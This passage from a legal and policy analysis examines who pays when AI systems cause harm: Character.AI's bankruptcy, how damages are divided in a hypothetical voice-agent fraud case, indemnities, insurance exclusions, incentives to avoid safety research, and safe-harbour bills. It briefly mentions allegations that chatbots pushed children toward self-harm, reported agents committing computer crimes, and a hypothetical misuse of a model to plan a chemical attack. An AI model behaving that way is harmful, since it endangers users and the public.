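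Character.AI told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its failure to generate enough cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Koebler (2026) writes in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

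Character.ai still faced claims after it settled *Garcia* and the related cases. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) mentions investigations by American states and foreign regulators, as well as private suits alleging that the chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the company and its two founders as defendants. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the bankrupt company. A state can usually continue a case to enforce its laws, but it must collect any money through the bankruptcy.

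Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and models at an auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims that Character.ai owns. The court has not yet approved either sale and will consider both at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

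Only $24.7 million of the winning bid for the app is cash, The News International reports. With Disney's payment, the two sales would bring in about $45 million, less than the company's debts. The company may have other money, since it listed assets between $50 million and $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). But lenders with security over its property and the professionals running the bankruptcy generally get paid before people with injury claims, who share what remains with the other ordinary creditors. Nobody outside the case can yet say how much that will be.

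Claimants will probably not be able to pursue the app's new owner. According to the court's notice of the sale, reprinted in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November also requires, before the sale closes, a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions". The app can therefore survive while most of the liability stays with the company that sold it.

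In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot release anyone who is not bankrupt from victims' claims without the victims' consent. Victims can therefore still sue a supplier further up the chain after its customer fails. If *Garcia* had still been running in October, Google would have been the only company in the case that could have paid a large award.

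Asbestos litigation followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. Johns-Manville, the biggest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust that took over its asbestos claims has in recent years paid about 5 per cent of each claim's value. Dozens of other companies later went bankrupt too. Lawyers turned to businesses with a weaker connection to asbestos, in what the plaintiffs' lawyer Richard Scruggs called the "endless search for a solvent bystander". These included the valve and pump makers in *O'Neil v. Crane*, who won. Victims may sue a supplier because it can pay, but they still have to show that it did something wrong.

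### Dividing the damages

Suppose a jury finds the developer 30 per cent responsible for the phone fraud, the deployer 20 per cent, and the fraudsters, who have vanished with the money, 50 per cent. Under several liability, each owes only its own share of the damages. The developer pays $6 million. The deployer owes $4 million but has only $2 million. The victims recover $8 million of the $20 million they are owed.

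Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole $20 million from any one of the wrongdoers, and they would choose the developer. The developer would then have a right of contribution, which lets a defendant that has paid more than its share recover the excess from the others. The others would owe it $14 million, but it could collect only the deployer's $2 million and nothing from the fraudsters, so it would end up paying $18 million.

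Most American states have cut back joint and several liability since the 1980s. California keeps it for economic losses, the only kind the phone-fraud victims suffered, but not for pain and distress. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole loss only if the jury finds it more than half responsible, so a developer with a 30 per cent share would pay only that share.

The criminal's share matters most, because it is usually large and almost never collectable. Under section 14 of the Restatement's 2000 volume on dividing damages, someone who carelessly fails to protect others from a specific risk of deliberate wrongdoing must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. A developer that should have required fraud checks fits that description and would owe $16 million.

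Florida's Supreme Court ruled differently in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), after an unknown attacker shot a man in a Wal-Mart car park. It held that the jury should divide responsibility only among the careless parties and leave the gunman out. Otherwise a company could reduce what it owed by blaming the crime it had failed to prevent. Under this rule, the developer's share in the phone-agent case would rise to 60 per cent and the deployer's to 40 per cent. Florida's legislature reversed the rule in 2023 for claims against property owners.

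| Rule | Developer finally pays | Deployer pays | Victims' remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| By share, counting the fraudsters | $6 million | $2 million | $12 million |
| By share, leaving the fraudsters out | $12 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| Section 14 of the Restatement | $16 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Joint and several liability | $18 million | $2 million | None |

The argument for joint and several liability is that somebody has to bear the risk that the deployer cannot pay, and the victims did not choose the deployer. A developer that provides hosted access directly can ask for the deployer's financial accounts before signing the contract. The objection is that a developer only 5 per cent responsible would face the same $18 million bill as one that was 30 per cent responsible. Developers might then refuse all small deployers, which would hurt honest start-ups and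 favour large companies.

Liability by share can still make a developer act. With a 10 per cent chance each year of having to pay $6 million, a developer that ignores the problem expects to lose $600,000 a year, which is more than the checks cost. If its share were 15 per cent, it would expect to lose only $300,000 and might do nothing. Under joint and several liability, the developer's incentive to act no longer depends on the percentage the jury assigns it. This rule is harder to justify for open weights, because a developer that publishes a model cannot check the finances of the companies that download it.

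### What the contracts can change

Developers try to settle these questions by contract. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 require customers to indemnify it (reimburse it) for outsiders' claims arising from the customer's own applications or from any use that breaks OpenAI's policies. In return, OpenAI indemnifies customers only for claims that its services infringe intellectual property. Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 contain a similar exchange. Both contracts also cap most of what the parties can recover from each other at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's cap does not apply to indemnities, so a deployer's promise to reimburse OpenAI has no upper limit.

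An indemnity can undo a court's division of responsibility. If the deployer were a large bank, the developer could pay the victims $20 million and then demand all of it back, including the 30 per cent that the jury had assigned to the developer, although courts in many states insist on very clear wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence. A developer that expects full reimbursement has less reason to worry about what the bank does. An indemnity from the deployer in the phone-agent case is nearly worthless, because the developer and the victims would be competing for the same $2 million.

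None of these clauses stops the victims from suing the developer for the full $20 million, because a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it and the victims' claim comes from tort law. If the deployer had paid $300,000 in fees that year and sued the developer over its own losses, the cap would usually limit its recovery to $300,000. The cap would also bind a bankruptcy trustee suing on the deployer's behalf, because the trustee takes over the deployer's rights with the same limits.

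A more useful clause would require the deployer to carry insurance. Suppose an insurer agreed to pay victims whether or not the deployer had been careless. Without customer checks, it would expect to pay $2 million a year, or $400 for each of the 5,000 customers. Checks that stopped half the fraud would reduce that to $1 million. The checks would cost $400,000, bringing the total to $280 a customer. The insurer would add its own costs and profit, but the deployer would save money by checking its customers, unlike a deployer that went uninsured and risked bankruptcy.

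### What insurers have done

Insurers have paid claims against insolvent companies before. Remington was bankrupt when it settled with the Sandy Hook families, and four of its insurers paid the $73 million. It is uncertain whether AI deployers will be able to buy similar protection, because insurers spent 2025 and 2026 excluding AI from ordinary policies while a few began to sell separate coverage.

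In January 2026, insurers began using new standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the American insurance industry. Insurers can add the clauses to general liability policies to exclude injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI. The clauses would not affect the phone-fraud victims, because general liability policies do not normally cover purely financial losses like theirs. Those victims would rely instead on the deployer's professional liability policy. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies of that type, which applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. A phone-agent company with this exclusion in its policy would have almost no cover for its main business.

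The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them then. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a fault in one developer's model that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurance works by pooling risks that seldom occur together, and deployers that share a model may all fail together. Misuse by separate groups of fraudsters is less likely to cause simultaneous losses, unless they all discover the same way around a safeguard.

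Developers have also had trouble buying enough insurance. In October 2025, the same newspaper reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to settle claims.

Dedicated AI insurance is growing from a small base. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for legal claims when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched that July, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and insures those that pass. Cover for poor performance may not help with misuse, however, because a phone agent that lies fluently for a fraudster is performing as well as one that works for a bank. A developer that asks deployers for proof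 of insurance would need to check whether the policy covers crimes by the deployer's customers.

### When the developer cannot pay either

Very large harms create the same problem for developers. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could spend $200 million on a safeguard that reduced the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, five times its cost. But the developer can never pay more than $100 billion, so the safeguard would save it only $100 million in expected damages, half the cost. Joint and several liability would not help, because there may be nobody richer to sue.

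Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability, has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, so that the developer pays for the larger risk while it still can. Existing law leaves limited room for this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. A near miss that did $1 million of damage would therefore seldom support more than $9 million in punitive damages.

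Nuclear law uses compulsory insurance instead. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of an American power reactor must buy a set amount of private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion. The operator's cover also protects the companies that supplied the reactor's parts, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. This resembles Andrew Ng's proposal for AI, but it is fair to victims because the operator must be insured. Without that requirement, exempting AI developers would leave many victims with a claim against a company like the phone service.

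### Why liability may discourage research

Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He argues that the prospect of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate new risks or publish what they find. This particularly troubles him because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

This is because victims who sue for negligence must show that the harm was foreseeable, and American courts let them demand the defendant's internal records. Suppose the developer of the model behind the phone agents pays for a study and learns that 0.4 per cent of the firms using such agents are fraudulent. If it then does nothing, the study becomes the victims' best evidence against it. Say the study raises their chance of winning from 30 to 60 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a fraud for which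 the developer would owe $18 million if it lost in court, its expected damages rise by $540,000 a year.

A developer that intended to act on the results would have much less to fear, because requiring the checks would be evidence of care. The incentive to stay ignorant is therefore strongest when a risk has no cheap remedy, because the developer would have to choose between withdrawing a profitable product and continuing to sell it with the danger on record. Many of the least understood AI risks have no cheap remedy.

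A developer that didn't know about a risk can still be liable, because courts also consider what a reasonable company would have known. But juries judge that partly by what the rest of the industry knew. If every developer avoided the same research, a victim would have little to compare any of them with.

Plaintiffs already use developers' disclosures against them. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over its own products. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite OpenAI's recent admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face to support concerns about agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A lawyer for the phone-fraud victims could similarly quote the warning about voice impersonation that OpenAI published with GPT-4o.

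The same complaints show that silence is risky too. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and they rely on whistleblowers to argue that it should have known better. Silence eventually hurt the asbestos companies as well. In 1935, the president of one of them wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the letter in the 1970s and used it to show juries that the industry had concealed the danger. The companies had kept selling asbestos for the four decades before outsiders read the letter.

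Some evidence from medicine suggests that disclosure need not increase lawsuits. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan at the time. A hospital also knows which patient it has harmed and can apologise, whereas a developer that publishes a study of fraud tells thousands of people it doesn't know that they might have a claim.

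### Encouraging developers to look and to publish

Lawmakers could punish concealment. California's SB 53 already forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Suppose a similar law covered hidden studies of telephone fraud, with the same maximum fine of $1 million. If officials discovered one concealment in ten, that fine would cost a developer $100,000 on average, while hiding the study might save it $540,000 a year. The fine would have to exceed $5.4 million to outweigh even one year's saving. Penalties for concealment also apply only to what a developer has found, so on their own they give it another reason not to investigate.

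Required testing deals with that problem, because a developer that must run a study cannot protect itself by avoiding it. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate risks properly. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are a step in this direction, though they concern the most severe dangers. For ordinary fraud, a regulator could require developers to sample the traffic of high-volume phone services each year and report how much appears to be criminal. Officials would have to know what to ask for, which is difficult when only the developer's staff understand a new risk.

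Ramakrishnan also suggests changing negligence law so that when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, the victim's case can go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Internal records would then matter less, and the developer would gain less from having no research in its files. As with his proposed duty of care, it is unclear whether this would cover a model that lied because a fraudster told it to.

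Another approach is to keep safety research out of court, as American law does in several fields. Victims of a plane crash who sue for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of the crash as evidence. A 2005 statute protects hospitals' confidential reports to patient safety organisations, but not patients' ordinary medical records. Under the federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs cannot use a company's decision to fix something after an accident to prove that it had been negligent.

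Blanket protection for AI developers' research would deprive victims of evidence they often cannot get elsewhere, and developers might label every embarrassing document as research. A narrower rule could protect only research that the developer published promptly, and only for long enough to let it respond. If the developer published its study of phone agents in March and had 90 days to act, victims of a fraud in April could not use the study against it, but victims of a fraud in December could if the developer still required no checks. The rule should not cover complaints about a particular deployer, because a developer can discover those without a research programme and has no good reason to put off reading them for 90 days.

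## One deployment under the three regimes

Suppose that each regime applies alone, in a simple form, to the phone-agent case. Under negligence, courts recognise a duty to the victims even though they lost only money. The liability shield is modelled on the gun Act but protects only the developer, so the victims can still sue the deployer. The end-use controls on phone agents are light, as they are for common products like acetone, and give victims no right to sue the developer.

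| | Negligence | Liability shield | End-use controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test for voice impersonation and add safeguards that are worth their cost | Nothing, unless a statute requires it | Register, and find out which of the model's abilities are on the official list |
| When it accepts the deployer | Ask how the deployer checks its customers, and require checks by contract | Nothing, unless a statute requires it | Identify the deployer, record its intended use and obtain its certificate that it checks customers |
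| While the service runs | Investigate complaints and obvious warning signs | Avoid actively helping a fraud | Keep records, compare use with the declaration and report suspicious activity |
| After the fraud is found | Have the fraudulent firms cut off, and drop the deployer if it refuses | Avoid actively helping a fraud | Report the firms and stop supplying them |
| Victims' recovery | $8 million to $20 million if they beat the developer in court, otherwise at most $2 million | At most $2 million, unless the developer broke a statute | At most $2 million, but checks might have halved the loss |
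| Developer's exposure | $6 million to $18 million if it loses, plus legal costs | The cost of having the case dismissed | Fines, loss of registration, and prosecution if it had reason to know of the fraud |

The ranges under negligence reflect the different ways in which courts divide damages.

The regimes differ most when the developer accepts the deployer. Before release, none of them could usefully require much, because honest banks and fraudsters want the same voice. Once the deployer has signed up 5,000 firms without asking who they are, somebody has to find the twenty fraudulent ones.

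If end-use controls had led the deployer to check its customers, and the checks had stopped half the fraud, the victims would have lost $10 million. A deployer that ran proper checks was probably not careless, so the remaining victims might not recover even the deployer's $2 million. Their losses after any recovery would be $8 million to $10 million, compared with at least $18 million under the shield.

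Fear of a negligence suit might also have persuaded the developer to require checks. The result would then resemble the one under end-use controls, with half as much fraud and little compensation for the remaining victims, because a developer is liable for negligence only if it was careless.

The developer's incentive to insist on checks depends partly on its chance of losing in court. Suppose that insisting would drive the deployer to a rival and cost the developer $300,000 a year in profit, and that the fraud has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year. If the developer would owe $18 million when it lost, insisting would save it money on average as long as the victims would win more than one case in six. If it would owe only $6 million, the victims would have to win more than half the time. In a state that counts the fraudsters' share of the fault, a developer that doubts a court would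 find a duty therefore has little financial reason to risk losing the customer.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose first that the deployer is the fraudster and invented the twenty firms as fronts. Its promise to check its customers is then worthless, so the developer has to investigate the deployer, which takes less work than checking 5,000 firms. End-use controls suit this case well because they require the developer to identify the buyer and ask its purpose, and the law can make a false answer a crime. In negligence, the developer is liable if it ignored warning signs in the application, but not if it made sensible enquiries and good forgeries fooled it. Under a shield, the victims could sue the thieves, who have probably hidden the money. They could sue the developer only if lawmakers had copied the gun Act's exception for negligent entrustment.

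A warning to the developer changes the answers more. Suppose the deployer is honest, but the developer received a dozen complaints about the deployer's service three months before most of the thefts. The negligence claim becomes much stronger, since the developer knew about this particular deployer and could have acted. Under end-use controls, the developer had to report what it knew, and continuing to supply the service might be a crime. Under the shield, the answer hardly changes. The Supreme Court held in the Mexico case that indifference is not assistance, so the developer could keep supplying the deployer on ordinary terms unless a statute said otherwise. The argument that suppliers cannot know what their customers do does not justify that result, because this developer had been warned.

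If the deployer downloaded open weights, the developer may not know the deployer exists. The victims would then have to argue that publishing the model was itself negligent. That claim would probably fail for a model that produces an ordinary speaking voice, which has many honest uses and many substitutes, and the victims would recover no more than they would under a shield. End-use controls could not work in their usual form because there is no sale at which the developer could question the buyer. Officials would have to forbid the release, exempt it, or place the duty on another company, such as the phone company that connects the calls. The Federal Communications Commission already requires American phone companies to know their customers and take effective measures against illegal calls.

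If one of the twenty firms got round the deployer's instructions and used the model to plan a chemical attack that killed 200 people, the rule against recovery for purely financial loss would no longer matter. Courts are also more willing to find a duty when the harm is this severe, and the developer could have prevented it with a safeguard in the model. Under a shield, the deployer's $2 million would give each bereaved family $10,000. End-use controls would move the dangerous ability to the strictest list, and a phone service would have no reason to receive it. These controls might prevent the attack but would not compensate the families if it happened.

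### Four tests of fit

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should often place the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent them at least expense. Here the deployer can check a customer for $80, and the developer can require the checks in its contract. Negligence law can hold both companies liable. A shield leaves the duty with the deployer alone, and the deployer has too little money for a $20 million claim to deter it. Under end-use controls, officials can assign each company its own task, but they may choose tasks that aren't worth doing. For example, checking every customer costs the same for a service that only takes restaurant bookings as for one whose customers write their own scripts, although the first is far less useful to a fraudster.

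A developer can most easily find out what the law expects under a shield, provided that the statutes outside it are clear. End-use controls are also fairly predictable because they specify which questions to ask and which records to keep, although the developer still has to judge what counts as suspicious. Negligence is the least predictable because courts define the standard only in later decisions.

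Open weights pose no difficulty for a shield, because it imposes no duties on the developer before or after release. Negligence can cover them if the inquiry focuses on what the developer could have learned and done before publishing. End-use controls work only if officials are willing to block the publication of some models. That may be acceptable for a model that can design a pathogen, but it would sacrifice a great deal to stop telephone fraud.

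Of the three regimes, only negligence is designed to compensate victims, and it requires that the developer was careless. Fraudsters with forged papers could get past a deployer and a developer who were both careful. None of the three regimes would make either company pay for that loss, though strict liability or compulsory insurance could.

Since each regime fails at least one test badly, legislators have tried to combine them.

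### A safe harbour for developers that vet their customers

A safe harbour would protect a developer from negligence suits if it met certain conditions. The developer might have to get a certificate from each deployer, monitor traffic where it can, and act on complaints. A developer that met them would know in advance that it was protected. In the phone-agent case, the developer never asked about customer checks, so the victims could sue it.

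California considered a broader version of this exchange. The original version of Senator Jerry McNerney's Senate Bill 813 would have required the state's attorney general to designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, explains that a certificate in force at the time of an injury would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. The defence would have protected deployers as well as developers. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

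The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Deployers would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because they would lose the defence only if someone could prove intent. Certifiers competing for business might lower their standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts can already take a company's compliance with good standards into account, which suggests that the defence would matter most when the standards were poor.

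McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. Victims could rebut the presumption with admissible evidence. Victims already have to prove carelessness in a negligence case, so developers would have gained little.

The presumption was gone by January 2026, when the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed no protection from liability among the bill's provisions. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the verification scheme "lacks clear incentives". It had also opposed the version with the strongest incentive, arguing that the bill would create new bodies instead of relying on established standards organisations and might leave out industry's views.

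The governor signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, but no developer has to hire one. An audit under a standard identified through the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. That adds little to existing law, so California's audits are voluntary and give developers no safe harbour.

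The original bill would not have affected the phone-fraud victims, because it covered injury and property damage but not stolen money. McNerney's amendments made clear that certifiers would assess particular models and applications, not companies, so a certificate would not show whether a model's developer asks deployers sensible questions. A safe harbour for vetting would need someone to inspect the developer's procedures and check that it follows them. Finding qualified inspectors may be difficult. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), business groups described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent".

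Other states are considering similar organisations. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that he expected more bills offering companies some legal protection in return for certification. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would license organisations that verify how companies reduce AI risks, and the Minnesota Legislature has a comparable bill. In *Chapter 426*, the Virginia General Assembly asked for a study of the idea by 1 November 2026.

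The main objection to any safe harbour, which the California committee raised, is that a developer that has met the conditions has little reason to do more, and victims lose their claim even if more care would have saved them. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by ending the protection once a developer has evidence against a particular deployer. They could also require the deployer to carry insurance that pays victims of its customers' crimes, if insurers are willing to sell it. Each added condition makes the safe harbour fairer to victims but less attractive to developers, who can decline it and risk being found liable in court.

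### Statutory duties whose breach opens the way to suit

A legislature could require the precautions instead of rewarding developers for taking them, and let victims sue a developer that skipped them. The shield would block all other claims, as it does for gun companies unless the predicate exception or another of the Act's exceptions applies.

In *What It Takes to Write Statutes that Hold the Firearms Industry Accountable*, Feldman (2024) defends the state laws written since 2021 to fit that exception. She argues that a duty to keep products from criminals is normal in other industries, where courts have let claims proceed against opioid distributors and against e-cigarette companies accused of marketing to schoolchildren. She also objects to the word "exception", because she reads the gun Act as listing the lawsuits that victims may bring, so victims who bring one are not asking for special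 treatment. The wording matters in practice because a judge who sees a claim as an exception to a general ban may read it narrowly.

A statute could require AI developers that provide hosted access to obtain a certificate of customer checks from any deployer whose product makes phone calls, and to investigate complaints within a week. The developer in the phone-agent case obtained no certificate, so the victims could sue. The statute could also cover financial losses, so the victims would not face the argument most likely to defeat a negligence claim. They would still have to prove that the missing checks would have stopped the firm that robbed them, unless the statute eased that burden too.

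This combination gives developers more certainty than a negligence rule would, and it gives victims more than a plain shield would. It would also help in the case of the developer who was warned, since ignoring the complaints would be a breach. It does little about open weights, because a developer can't collect certificates from companies it has never dealt with.

Its main weakness is the drafting. A requirement to use "reasonable controls" would bring back most of the uncertainty of negligence. If the statute instead requires a certificate for products that make phone calls, fraudsters can switch to voice messages in a chat app, much as methamphetamine makers switched from bulk ephedrine to tablets. Broad laws can also reopen the gap, as in *Soto*. Feldman describes a similar case, *Prescott v. Slide Fire*, in which victims of the 2017 Las Vegas shooting sued the maker of bump stocks, devices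 that make a rifle fire much faster. A federal court let them rely on Nevada's general law against deceptive trade practices.

California took the opposite course in SB 813, which says that failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make a company liable. Officials can more easily set ambitious standards because a mistake in them won't lead directly to damages, but companies have less reason to meet those standards.

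### Strict duties for a short list of capabilities

A legislature could also separate models the way chemical law separates ephedrine from acetone. Developers would have strict duties before releasing a model with certain dangerous abilities, and negligence law would govern everything else. Ramakrishnan also wants regulation before release alongside negligence, and calls it "urgently required".

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside testing of models above a certain computing threshold, in an essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, as aviation officials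 can ground an unsafe aeroplane. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer and give them access to its most capable models and unredacted risk reports. Anthropic would have to comply too, though large developers can bear the cost more easily than small competitors.

Unlike customer checks, this kind of testing would happen early enough to cover open-weight models. It would also be easier for officials to manage than supervising every use of AI. When an earlier draft of SB 813 proposed a seven-member commission to set standards, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could understand AI in health care, finance, transport and every other field. Officials who had to understand only four dangers would need a narrower range of experts.

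Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (2026) illustrates how a statute could preserve negligence for abilities that are not on the list. In a product liability case, the bill would make a developer liable only if the victim proved that it had failed to take reasonable care, such as in designing the product. In Congress, the strict duties and the negligence rule have appeared in separate proposals. Trahan released her draft on suing developers on the same day in October 2026 that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Senate negotiators' draft that Stan describes would impose the strict duties, but its override of state AI laws might reach far enough to remove the negligence rule.

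The strongest objection is that the list's boundary is hard to draw. Cyberattacks are the hardest of Amodei's four dangers to define, because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. A broad definition would bring much ordinary programming under the strict rules, and a narrow one would miss new methods of attack. Telephone fraud would fall outside the list under either definition, so the victims would again have to sue in negligence, where the rule on purely financial loss could defeat their claims unless lawmakers changed it.
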